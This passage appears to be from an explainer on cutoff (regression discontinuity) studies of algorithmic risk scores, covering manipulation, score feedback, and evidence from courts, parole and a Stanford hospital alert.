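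The range above ignores sampling error. With so few claims, the always-assigned share could be anything from zero to almost 40%. If it were 38%, even a small increase in errors would be possible. Ten times as many claims would make the estimate of the share much more precise, but the gap between 2.5 and 20 would remain, because more data of the same kind can't show which claims the caseworkers lifted.

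The direction of manipulation matters a lot. Suppose instead that 125 claims lie just below 70 and 100 just above, because 25 claimants manipulated their scores to avoid review, and that the error rates are still 20% and 14%. The unreviewed claims then contain 25 errors. If all 25 errors are in the manipulated claims, the other 100 have none, and review appears to raise the error rate by 14 points. If none are, the other 100 have an error rate of 25%, and review lowers it by 11 points. So the analyst can't tell whether review helps.

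Both calculations assume that manipulation goes in only one direction. When suspicious caseworkers and impatient claimants move claims in opposite directions, as in the earlier example, the formula gives a share of zero and the bounds shrink to a single, wrong number. An analyst therefore has to find out who can change the inputs and what they want. If staff also skip some reviews, the bounds become more complicated, because nobody knows how many of the skipped reviews were for always-assigned claims.

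The same subtraction can help the agency find out whose claims caseworkers lift. Suppose self-employed people file 25% of the claims just below 70 and 30% of those just above. They then account for 37.5 of the 125 claims above, and should account for 25 of the 100 potentially assigned ones. The remaining 12.5 are half of the 25 always-assigned claims, so caseworkers are lifting self-employed people's claims far more often than other people's.

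Gerard and colleagues applied their bounds to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where they found clear manipulation at an eligibility cutoff. They could still conclude that taking up the insurance increased the time it covered by at least 35.4 days. They would have missed this finding if they had dropped the study after it failed the density test.

### Removing suspect cases or using earlier scores

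Some analysts deal with manipulation by using a doughnut-hole design, in which they drop the cases nearest the cutoff and run the comparison on the rest. At the benefits agency, they might leave out every claim scoring between 68 and 72 and extend the fitted lines across the gap to 70.

Excluding claims near the cutoff works only if every manipulated claim's original and changed scores both fall within the excluded range. A caseworker who deletes a debt may lower a claim's score from 75 to 66, which moves it to the other side of the comparison even though both scores are outside that range. The fitted lines also have to stay accurate across the gap in the data. With a bandwidth of 10, evenly spread claims and equal weights, excluding two points on each side raises the standard error by more than half.

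Gerard and colleagues add that it's unclear which claims the estimate describes. The fitted lines extend the trend from scores further away to predict outcomes at 70, perhaps as they would be if nobody could manipulate scores, but no such group of claims exists. Manipulation may still be a problem even if the estimate barely changes when the nearest cases are left out.

Scores from before anyone changed them are better to use. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) uses such scores for mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers could approve applications with good ratings on their own, but a risk manager had to review those with poor ratings and could reject them. Among loans worth 90% to 100% of the property's value, for which review started at a rating of 6, defaults within two years were about 3.3 points lower when a risk manager was involved. The estimate was 2.9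 points when Berg used the officer's first set of inputs as an instrument for review, so officers' later edits explained little of the reduction.

These default rates cover only loans the bank granted. They suggest that the risk managers turned away riskier applicants than they accepted, but they don't show how many good borrowers the managers also refused.

Officers can manipulate first inputs too. An officer who has learned which values pass can enter debts of €10,000 at the first attempt. Berg and colleagues found that more experienced officers' loans defaulted more often even after controlling for the number of attempts, and they suspect that experienced officers need fewer tries to get the rating they want.

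### Scores recalculated after an alert

A score can also change because of the review it triggers. Hospitals recalculate their alert scores many times during a patient's stay. A treated patient may improve, which lowers the next score, or nurses may take more readings and record an abnormal one, which raises it. The analyst needs a single running variable for each patient. One option is the highest score of the stay, which researchers used to evaluate Stanford's deterioration alert.

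Subir Hait shows what can go wrong in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a preprint dated November 2026. In his model, the hospital scores each patient twice, and the threshold is zero. Let $X$ be the first score and $Z$ the second score that the patient would have without treatment. If the first score triggers an alert, treatment changes the second score by an amount $K$:

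$$S=\begin{cases}Z-K & \text{if } X\ge 0\\ Z & \text{if } X<0\end{cases}\qquad M=\max(X,S)$$

$M$ is the maximum score. A positive $K$ lowers the second score and a negative $K$ raises it.

The maximum correctly shows, for every patient, whether there was an alert. If the first score reached zero, the maximum is at least zero whatever happens afterwards. If it didn't, the patient hasn't been treated yet, so treatment can't have affected the second score, which alone determines whether there is an alert. In this model, everyone with an alert gets treated.

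When patients are compared by their maximum score, those just above the threshold of zero are not comparable to those just below it, because treatment brings patients with a worse outlook into the comparison on the upper side only. Suppose a patient's first score is barely above zero, and treatment lowers their second score to −0.4 from the 0.6 it would have been. Their maximum is then barely above zero, so the analyst compares them with patients whose scores never passed zero. A patient with a first score barely below zero gets no early treatment. If their second score is 0.6, their maximum is also 0.6, which is too far from the threshold for them to be included in the comparison.

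In one of Hait's examples, both scores are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Without treatment, a patient's risk of a bad outcome is 40% plus 20 percentage points times $Z$. Treatment lowers that risk by four percentage points, regardless of when it happens. The table covers patients whose maximum is very close to zero, scaled to 100 patients just below zero. In the middle column, treatment lowers every later score by 1. In the right-hand column, it lowers half of them by 1 and raises the other half by 1.

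| | Just below | Just above, later scores all fall | Just above, half fall and half rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum was the first score | 50 patients, 30% risk | 100 patients, 40% risk | 50 patients, 40% risk |
| Maximum was the second score | 50 patients, 40% risk | 50 patients, 40% risk | 50 patients, 40% risk |
| Average risk without treatment | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| Observed risk | 35% | 36% | 36% |

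Treatment reduces everyone's risk by four percentage points, but the analyst sees risk rise from 35% to 36% at the threshold because patients just above it started with a risk five points higher than those just below.

In the middle column, the density gives a warning, because there are 150 patients just above the threshold and only 100 just below. Hait proves that if feedback moves every score in the same direction, or leaves it unchanged, the bias equals the relative jump in the density times a difference in risk:

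$$\text{bias}=\frac{f_+-f_-}{f_+}\,(r_K-r_0)$$

Here $f_-$ and $f_+$ are the densities just below and just above, $r_0$ is the risk just below, and $r_K$ is the untreated risk of the patients whom feedback adds or removes. The 50 extra patients have an untreated risk of 50%, so the bias is $\tfrac{50}{150}\times(50-35)=5$ points. With one-way feedback, an exactly smooth density therefore means no bias. If the density jumps, doctors can bound the bias if they can say how different the extra patients might be. In another of Hait's examples, the relative jump is 20%, and an analyst who assumes that the risks differ by at most ten points could bound the bias at two points. Without that assumption, the bound would be 20 points.

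In the right-hand column, there are 100 patients on each side of the threshold, so the density shows no sign of the bias, which is still five points. Patients whose scores rise after treatment leave the area near the threshold, and sicker patients whose scores fall take their place. To get bounds in this case, the analyst has to assume a limit on how many patients feedback moves in total, which can't be determined from the maximum scores. Even with the right limit, Hait's bounds for this example run from a nine-point reduction in risk to an 11-point increase.

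With more data, the usual 95% interval is less likely to contain the true effect, because it narrows around a biased estimate. In simulations of the right-hand case, the interval contained the true effect 81.5% of the time with 20,000 patients, but only 32.5% of the time with 200,000. A narrower bandwidth doesn't help either, since the two groups differ right at the threshold. Adjusting for other patient characteristics with machine learning mainly narrowed the interval around the biased estimate.

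Using the first score as the running variable can fix the comparison, because no alert precedes that score. Everyone just above zero on the first score gets treatment, and so do the half of those just below whose second score later crosses the threshold. The design is therefore fuzzy, with a first stage of 50 percentage points. Risk falls by two points at the cutoff, and dividing by 0.5 recovers the four-point effect. This estimate is less precise, varying about twice as much across simulations as the estimate from the maximum score.

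The correction works only if early and late treatment are equally effective, which is doubtful for a patient who is getting worse by the hour. Suppose early treatment lowers risk by four points and late treatment by only two. Patients just above the threshold gain four points, and those just below gain one on average, since only half of them get treatment later. The jump is three points, and dividing it by 0.5 gives six, which is more than either treatment achieves. The undivided three points are still the effect of an alert at the first assessment compared with waiting to see whether the next score triggers one.

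Hait's preprint shows that this bias is possible, but it doesn't assess any clinical study, including the one at Stanford. Its model has only two assessments and leaves out discharges, deaths between scores and ignored alerts. Hait says he hasn't shown that balanced feedback occurs in any hospital, though he thinks feedback in both directions is plausible for machine-learning scores that use the patient's record. After an alert, clinicians order more tests, and the orders themselves may raise the next score while the treatment lowers it. If a hospital stores every score and alert with its time, analysts can compare results based on the first score with results based on the maximum.

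### Scores with only a few values

Many tools produce only a few values, such as the ten categories of COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use. If the agency scored claims from 1 to 10 and reviewed those scoring 8 or above, the nearest unreviewed claims would all score 7, so there would be no limit to estimate at the cutoff.

The analyst then has to assume how much outcomes would differ between the two categories without review. Suppose rent arrears rise by two percentage points from each category to the next, reaching 12% in category 7, but are 17% in category 8. If the last step would also have been two points without review, arrears in category 8 would have been 14%, so review added three points. But arrears might have started to rise faster. If the step could have been anywhere from one to three points, the effect is between two and four points. If it could have been as large as five,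 the effect could be zero. Noack and Rothe's method for scores with few values uses limits on the size of this step to construct confidence sets.

Berg's main estimate for mortgage ratings, for example, used only the two grades on each side of the cutoff. A straight line fits any two averages perfectly, so the data can't show whether the true relationship bends. He had better evidence from before the bank required risk managers to review these loans, when defaults did not drop between ratings 5 and 6. Comparing the two periods requires only the assumption that the difference between these grades would have stayed about the same without the review requirement, not that the relationship is a straight line.

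The agency may also be able to recover a finer score. If its software calculates a risk of, say, 23.4% before sorting claims into categories, the boundary between categories 7 and 8 is a precise cutoff on the original scale. If the agency kept the original risks, the analyst can use them as the running variable. The boundary between categories 6 and 7 is then a good placebo test, because the category on the screen changes there but the review rule does not.

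Manipulation is harder to detect when the score takes only a few values. The number of claims in categories 7 and 8 could differ even without manipulation, and the standard density test requires a continuous score. Cattaneo and Titiunik cite a separate test for discrete scores. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) instead bounds the effect. Its method estimates how many cases there would have been at each score without manipulation, assuming that the counts follow a particular single-peaked shape, and then finds the largest and smallest effects consistent with that estimate.

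### When the model changes

After an agency or vendor retrains its model, the same score may go to different kinds of cases. Suppose 12% of claims scoring 70 are invalid under the old model and 20% under the new one. A comparison at a review cutoff of 70 is still valid within each version, because the score a claim received at the time determined whether it went to review. Pooling the versions is also valid if the cutoff stayed at 70, but the result is an average of two effects, weighted by how many claims each version placed near the cutoff.

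Comparing the two model versions is riskier. If reviewers stop 40% of invalid payments under both, they prevent 4.8 wrong payments per 100 claims before the update and 8 afterwards. A manager might credit a new training course for the improvement, even though the reviewers are working exactly as before on a different set of claims.

The analysis fails if the agency rescores old claims with the new model and overwrites the original scores. The first stage at 70 will look weak or disappear, because the new score was not used to decide who was reviewed. If the model updates nightly, the date beside each original score may be enough to identify the version that produced it.

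Review can also influence the new model. Reviewers find errors that nobody would notice in automatically paid claims, so the training data contain more recorded errors among the kinds of claims that used to score above 70. The retrained model may score those claims even higher, though they may be no more likely to be invalid than others. A comparison at the new cutoff is still valid, since claims at 69.9 and 70.1 still resemble each other. But earlier reviews now partly determine which claims score near 70, so an estimate made under the old model may not apply well to them.

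## What have cutoff studies found in courts and parole?

In courts and parole, a human usually decides on both sides of the cutoff, and crossing it changes only the label or recommendation the decision-maker sees. Cutoff studies there can measure how far judges, parole boards and parole officers rely on an algorithm's advice, but not how they compare with an algorithm deciding alone. Some studies also track whether people later reoffend, and one, from Georgia, tries to measure the effect of overriding the algorithm's advice.

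### How much a recommendation changes sentences

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies for their risk of reoffending. The sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment such as probation instead of jail or prison, for anyone who scored below a cutoff. The judge still chose the sentence, so the jump at the cutoff measures how judges respond to a change in the recommendation.

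Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), which covers 9,404 people scored in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, sentences were 1.75 months longer just above the cutoff, and the average sentence was 10.7 months. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.3 months for the difference.

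Judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the guidelines recommended for diversion. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have diverted many of these people without it. Suppose judges divert 40 of every 100 people just below the cutoff and 34 of every 100 just above it, and jail the rest. They would have diverted about 34 of the 40 without the tool.

The jump also doesn't show on which side of the cutoff judges changed their behaviour. They may have become more lenient with people labelled low-risk, harsher with people who narrowly missed the label, or both. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after Virginia adopted the tool, using defendants whom the tool didn't cover as a control group. They found that overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders hardly changed, and they conclude that judges gave less jail and prison time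 to people with low scores and more to people with high ones.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another Virginia study of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Its headline finding fits this account, since low-risk offenders can get less jail time while total jail time stays the same.

Incarceration rates and sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia's courts adopted a separate risk score for them. A score above the cutoff raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below, and their sentences were 34% longer. This jump can be misleading as a measure of the tool's overall effect, because it compares people on either side of the cutoff, not sentencing before and after the courts adopted the tool.

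Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover by letting them share the blame if someone they released reoffended. Judges can expect public anger in that case, but not when they jail someone harmless.

The size of the jump also varies between judges. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the jump at the low-risk cutoff for each judge and identified the courts where the low-risk label seemed to matter most. They found no statewide effect of the tool on racial disparities, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the most responsive courts. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

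Most courts that use COMPAS, a commercial tool that sorts defendants into ten risk categories, do not get a recommendation from it. The tool labels categories 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, so crossing either of its two cutoffs changes the label. Cowgill used these cutoffs in a 2018 working paper on bail in Broward County, Florida. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), he examined how judges sometimes let the scores guide bail and argued that longer bail time affects defendants' later behavior, including whether they reoffend.

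If Cowgill is right, later arrests are a flawed check on COMPAS's accuracy. People in category 5 may be arrested at a different rate from people in category 4 partly because they were riskier and partly because the court treated them differently after seeing the label. His paper is weaker evidence than the Virginia study because his CV doesn't list it among his publications or working papers (Cowgill, 2023), and because the courts may have been looking at a different score. The Broward data contain a separate COMPAS score for the risk of missing court, which may be the one meant for bail.

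*Algorithms in Judges' Hands* also studies Broward County, but it compares over ten thousand court records from before and after the county introduced COMPAS, so it isn't a cutoff study.

### Kentucky and the difference in discontinuities

The jump in Virginia can be attributed to the recommendation only if nothing else changes at the same score. In Kentucky, the risk label changed at the same score as the recommendation. Judges there saw a risk level for each arrested person, which changed from moderate to high at a certain score. From June 2011, the state also recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A defendant just below the high-risk cutoff then had both a milder label and a lenient recommendation, so a simple cutoff comparison would have measured their combined effect.

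Albright separates them by using the period before June 2011, when the label already changed at the cutoff but there was no recommendation. The method is called a difference in discontinuities. The analyst estimates the jump at the cutoff in each period and subtracts the earlier one from the later one. Let $D$ be the drop in the share of lenient bail decisions as the score crosses into the high-risk range, $\ell$ the part due to the label and anything else that was there all along, and $r$ the part due to the recommendation. Then

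$$D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}=(\ell+r)-\ell=r$$

The figures below are invented, but they show the arithmetic.

| Lenient bail decisions | Just below the high-risk cutoff | Just above | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2011 | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| After June 2011 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The recommendation would account for 12 of the 20 points. The defendants on the two sides of the cutoff don't have to be comparable, as long as they differ by the same amount in both periods. This is a weaker assumption than an ordinary cutoff comparison requires, but the design also needs data from before the change, scored in the same way. Albright used court reports to find a period when the formula stayed the same but the recommendations changed.

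The subtraction fails if the effect of the label itself changed in June 2011, and there is reason to think it did, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level. Judges who had never looked at it before might have started to, which would make $\ell$ larger in the second period. Suppose the label causes a 10-point drop when judges look at it, and they looked at it in 80% of cases before the change and in all cases after. The earlier drop is then 8 points, and the later one is 10 points plus the effect of the recommendation. If the recommendation's true effect is 10 points, the later drop is 20 points and the difference in discontinuities is 12, which overstates the true effect by two points.

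Albright estimated that judges used the label in 80% of cases before June 2011. The estimate comes from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same, so any jump there comes from the label. If the jump was 4 points before June 2011 and 5 points afterwards, and if judges used the label in every case afterwards, they must have used it in four fifths of cases before. The estimate assumes that this share also applies at the cutoff between moderate and high risk, but judges may have paid more attention to the word "high" than to "moderate".

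In the real data, Albright's plain difference-in-discontinuities method estimated that the recommendation made lenient bail about 40% more common among defendants near the high-risk cutoff. After allowing for judges who had ignored the risk level, Albright puts the effect at 30% to 40%. That range comes from the April 2025 version of the paper, while the November 2024 abstract gave only the 40% figure. These are relative increases, so if judges would otherwise have made a lenient decision in 40% of cases, the recommendation would raise that to between 52% and 56%.

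A further check uses defendants with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors. Any judge can see that these defendants are low-risk, so the label gives judges no new information. Lenient bail still became about 15 percentage points more common for them, relative to high-risk defendants, who got no lenient recommendation. This is hard to explain if recommendations affect decisions only by informing judges.

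The difference in discontinuities doesn't completely isolate the effect of the recommendation, though. Kentucky's House Bill 463 introduced the duty to justify money bail for these defendants at the same time as the recommendation, so the method can't separate their effects.

In Albright's interpretation, a recommendation shifts blame away from the judge, much like the political cover in Virginia. Two other studies that Albright describes also found that recommendations affect decisions. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their risk tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases where officials had miscalculated the guideline sentence, and found that a recommendation that was accidentally too high or too low still moved the actual sentence among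 otherwise similar cases. Such mistakes can happen at any score, so this evidence isn't limited to cases near a cutoff.

### What happens to reoffending

The Kentucky estimates concern what judges decided. Whether those decisions left anyone better off is much harder to measure at a cutoff. In Virginia, only six more people per 100 went to jail just above the cutoff than just below it. If jail stopped 20 of every 100 people from reoffending within three years, which would be a large effect, reoffending would differ by only 1.2 percentage points between the two sides. A study with 9,404 people, most of them not near the cutoff, would probably miss that difference.

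Stevenson and Doleac used the low-risk cutoff as an instrument for incarceration and found that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. But the low-risk recommendation also shortened sentences, possibly including those of people who would have been incarcerated on either side of the cutoff. Some of the effect they attribute to being incarcerated may therefore come from being incarcerated for longer.

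Kuziemko (2013), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, used the same approach for parole in Georgia. The parole board's guidelines recommended how long an inmate should serve, based on the inmate's risk score and the severity of the crime. The recommended time jumped at the scores separating risk groups. The board could depart from the recommendation, so here too the cutoff changed only the recommendation, and people made the decision on both sides. Kuziemko found that more time in prison reduced reoffending. Like the Virginia estimate, hers measures the effect of the punishment and doesn't show whether the board did better or worse when it departed from its guidelines.

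Reoffending apparently didn't fall after Virginia adopted its risk tool, although it should have if jail reduces reoffending and the tool moved jail time towards riskier people. The before-and-after comparison in the *Online Appendix* covers 64,594 defendants. Before adoption, about 19% of eligible defendants were convicted of a new felony within three years. The comparison estimates that adoption raised that rate by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.8), which nearly excludes any reduction. With six years of data instead of four, the estimate is 1.1 points (about 0.1 to 2.0), which would mean that reoffending rose slightly.

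This result is very different from the forecasts. One well-known simulation of bail suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, but the simulation assumed that the algorithm decided who stayed in jail, with no input from judges.

Part of the explanation is that the score predicts reoffending rather poorly. A randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac trained a more complex model on far more information, including race, and it reached 59%, so the problem isn't that Virginia built a bad tool. People convicted of minor nonviolent felonies are fairly similar, which makes it hard to predict who will reoffend.

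The judges also had other aims. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges gave young defendants sentences about 23% shorter. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of going to jail by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

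Results from Pennsylvania are more encouraging. Berk (2017), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism*, evaluated forecasts of whether inmates were likely to be arrested for a violent or a nonviolent crime. The parole board decided every case, with or without a forecast. To study the board's decisions, Berk compared cases with and without forecasts, a division that was close to a natural experiment. To study arrests after release, he used a generalised form of regression discontinuity.

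The forecasts didn't seem to change how many inmates the board released, but they changed which ones. On balance, the evidence pointed to fewer arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes. The arrest finding is less secure than the release finding, because only released inmates can be arrested and the forecasts changed who was released.

Pennsylvania's board may have had more to gain than Virginia's judges because a parole board mainly has to predict what an inmate will do next, whereas a judge also has to decide what the crime deserves. The Texas results fall between those of the other two states. Sloan and colleagues compared arrests before and after scoring began and found that it led to less detention before trial and more release without money bail, mostly for poor defendants. Violent offences before trial didn't increase, but there were signs of a small increase in nonviolent ones.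 Many officials would consider it a success to release more people with so little additional crime.

### Georgia parole officers who override the score

None of these studies measures the effect of an individual override, but *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper on parole supervision in Georgia, claims to. An algorithm there gives each parolee a score from 1 to 10. The recommended level is standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision, the strictest, for 9 or 10. The officer can choose a stricter or lighter level. The researchers limited the sample to 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff (5, 6, 8 or 9), and looked at whether police arrested them again within three years.

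Assamidanov and Powell report that overrides to stricter supervision reduced the share of people arrested again by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on which controls the regression includes. With the most controls, the 95% interval is a reduction of 2.5 to 7.9 points. Overrides to lighter supervision made no clear difference, with estimates ranging from a reduction of 1.1 points to an increase of 1.5. They conclude, perhaps wrongly, that officers know when to be strict and can safely be lenient.

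Their paper describes the method as a threshold analysis combined with the random assignment of parole officers, but its main regression compares parolees whose officers overrode the recommendation with parolees whose officers followed it. That comparison is not a threshold analysis, and it doesn't use the random assignment, since the regression has no variable for the officer. Keeping only scores near a cutoff doesn't make the officers' choices random.

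The paper's own figures show what the regression compares. These are the shares arrested again within three years:

| Recommended level | Officer followed it | Stricter override | Lighter override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (score 5) | 54.5% of 1,771 | 51.8% of 371 | none possible |
| High (scores 6 and 8) | 63.3% of 2,979 | 56.3% of 570 | 62.4% of 943 |
| Specialised (score 9) | 68.1% of 1,407 | none possible | 66.6% of 311 |

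Across all levels, police arrested 61.9% of the people whose officers followed the recommendation and 54.5% of those with a stricter override. The raw gap is 7.3 points, and the paper's estimate without controls, 7.4 points, is the same gap apart from rounding.

Part of the gap comes from the 1,407 high-risk people in the bottom row. They have a score of 9 and cannot get a stricter override, because specialised supervision is already the strictest level. They therefore raise the arrest rate of the comparison group but have no counterparts in the override group. Comparing only people with the same recommended level, and weighting by the number of stricter overrides, reduces the gap to 5.3 points. For people recommended for standard supervision, the gap is 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

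(The paper's summary of parolees' characteristics has the counts the other way round, with 1,254 stricter overrides and 941 lighter ones. The counts in the table above must be the right ones, because only they reproduce the paper's averages for the whole sample.)

Assamidanov and Powell accept that officers don't override at random, but they argue that the bias works against their finding. Officers presumably choose stricter supervision for people they think are more likely to reoffend. Such people should have more arrests than the comparison group, so if they have fewer, the true effect of stricter supervision must be larger than the estimate.

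The argument is reasonable, and the paper's data allow a test of it. If officers were strict with people who were likelier to be arrested again, the records should show it. They show something more mixed:

| Average before release | Officer followed the recommendation | Stricter override |
|---|---|---|
| Felony arrests | 5.61 | 5.08 |
| Property arrests | 2.18 | 1.88 |
| Drug arrests | 1.89 | 1.26 |
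| Violent arrests | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Years in prison | 1.66 | 2.49 |
| Age at release | 31.9 | 33.0 |

The officers were strict with people who had a more violent past but fewer arrests overall. They may have been more concerned with how serious a new crime would be than with how likely it was. The study's outcome counts any new felony or misdemeanour arrest, so a shoplifting arrest counts the same as an assault arrest. Older people with fewer property and drug arrests probably have a lower risk of being arrested for something, with or without strict supervision, which would bias the results in favour of the study's finding.

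The regressions point the same way. Taking criminal history into account shrinks the estimated reduction from 8.0 points to 6.0, when it should grow if the authors were right about the bias. Adding the conditions of parole, such as electronic monitoring or a ban on contacting the victim, raises it to 6.6. The authors' argument would predict an increase, but this one is much smaller than the earlier drop.

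The last set of controls, which lowers the estimate to 5.2, covers events during supervision, some of which may be consequences of the override itself. Officers may also know things that aren't in any record, and these could bias the estimate in either direction. The data don't show that the true effect must be larger than the estimate.

The lower arrest rate could also be partly due to time spent in prison. Stricter supervision may catch more violations of parole rules, and some violators go back to prison, where police can't arrest them for a new crime on the street.

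A real cutoff estimate would compare everyone who scored 5 with everyone who scored 6, whatever supervision their officers chose. This looks feasible because officers followed the recommendation in 74% of cases. About 17% of people who scored 5 got more than standard supervision, compared with 79% of those recommended for high supervision. The jump of around 60 percentage points is probably somewhat smaller right at the cutoff, since the paper's table combines scores of 6 and 8. The comparison would estimate the effect of stricter supervision on people near the cutoff, but not the effect of overrides. The analyst would also still have to assume how much arrests would rise between the two scores if supervision were the same.

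### Using judges instead of a cutoff

To study overrides, an analyst needs something close to random that affects whether a person gets one. The assignment of cases to judges can provide this, but a cutoff can't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) used judge assignment to study bail.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 2,000 defendants, who are randomly split into two similar groups of 1,000, one for each of two judges. The first judge overrides the recommendation and detains 100, and 180 of the 900 released defendants miss court or commit a new offence. The second judge detains 200, and 170 of the 800 released defendants do so. If the second judge detained everyone the first would have detained, plus 100 more, those extra 100 overrides prevented only 10 cases of misconduct. Detaining 100 of the first judge's 900 released defendants at random would have prevented about 20, so the second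 judge's extra overrides did worse than random selection.

This comparison shows how accurate overrides are without anyone knowing what the detained defendants would have done. It is harder to make with real judges than in the example, because they differ in what they notice as well as in how strict they are. Angelova and colleagues therefore needed further assumptions to estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it.

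NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) also examines what separates these judges from the other 10%. It shows how release rates changed after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. Low-skill judges reacted more than high-skill judges did, although the case was unrelated to the defendants who came next. Some overrides therefore seem to be reactions to a frightening case the judge heard earlier in the week.

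Assamidanov and Powell could try the same approach with parole officers if assignment really was random. They would calculate how often each officer chooses stricter supervision for other parolees, and then compare people assigned to strict officers with people assigned to lenient ones. But the same officer may also supervise the parolee for months, find a treatment programme and decide whether to report a missed appointment. An officer who chooses stricter supervision may be strict in these tasks too, and the comparison would attribute the effects of all of them to the override. A judge who sets bail usually has less to do with the defendant afterwards.

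### Why following the advice may not help

The studies show that recommendations change decisions, but by very different amounts. In Virginia, a recommendation to divert someone changed whether the judge used jail for about 6 in 100 people near the cutoff. In Georgia, the recommended level of supervision seems to change the actual level for more than half. A supervision level is an administrative matter that an officer can revise later, while a sentencing judge has to consider guidelines, lawyers and a tradition of leniency towards young people. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions a good deal, perhaps because the recommendation was for leniency and meant they would not bear all the blame.

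There is less evidence on outcomes. Virginia's tool changed sentences without reducing reoffending, Pennsylvania's forecasts probably reduced arrests, and the Kentucky estimates cover only bail decisions. Even together, Virginia's result and the finding that most bail judges override badly do not show that judges should simply follow the tools. Angelova and colleagues judge an override by whether the defendant misses court or reoffends before trial, which is close to what the law asks a bail judge to consider. But a Virginia judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old may already know that the score is right. The judge would probably make the same decision again, even though it counts as a mistake when measured by reoffending.

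## What have cutoff studies found in hospitals, schools and child protection?

In hospitals and schools, a cutoff usually determines who gets extra attention. For example, a nurse and a doctor discuss a patient, a case manager phones a recently discharged patient, or a counsellor sees a red label next to a student's name. The attention is supposed to prevent the outcome that the score predicts. If it works, people just on the risky side of the cutoff should do better than people just on the safe side.

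### The deterioration alert at Stanford

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores the risk that a patient's condition will soon worsen from 0 to 100. Software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 measures in the patient's record. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied an alert that Stanford Hospital introduced in four general medical units during 2021. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician and asked them to confer, using a checklist of possible causes. They were supposed to consider preventive steps but didn't have to take any.

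Stanford chose the cutoff after testing the score on 6,232 patients. At a cutoff of 65, about one in five flagged patients deteriorated, and the score flagged about one in five of all the patients who deteriorated.

The study covered 9,938 patients up to November 2022 and used each patient's highest score as the running variable. Only 963 patients had a highest score within 7 points of the cutoff of 65. The main outcome was an escalation, meaning a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiopulmonary arrest. The escalation rate was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the cutoff than just below it.

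| Outcome | Bandwidth | Change at the cutoff, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | 7.00 | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.04 | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or arrest | 8.24 | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | 9.72 | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any escalation or death | 8.17 | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |

These are effects of sending the alert, whether or not the staff then conferred. The study found no clear effect on deaths, but the interval is so wide that the alert could have prevented six deaths per 100 patients at the cutoff or caused almost as many.

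The main estimate, a benefit of 10.4 points, is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 4.9 points. Any estimate below about 9.6 points would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were five points, an estimate would have been significant only if it was nearly double the true effect. The true benefit could therefore quite plausibly be smaller than 10.4 points.

Standard software recommended a bandwidth of 6.09 points, but Gallo and colleagues used 7 because they thought an outlier below the cutoff had distorted the recommendation. Their choice gave a smaller effect (10.4 points instead of 11.9). The result is still somewhat suspect because the interval includes zero at every bandwidth above 9. A wider bandwidth should narrow the interval, so the estimated effect must have shrunk.

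The effect at narrow bandwidths may have been partly luck, or the true relationship may be curved, so that straight lines fit badly over a wide range of scores. The second explanation has some support, because Gallo and colleagues also fitted curves with a bandwidth of 10.22 and found a fall of 14.3 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 26.0. However, the interval for the main result appears to be an ordinary one, which ignores uncertainty about bias. If correcting for this widened the interval by as much as in the Turkish election data, it would run from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of one.

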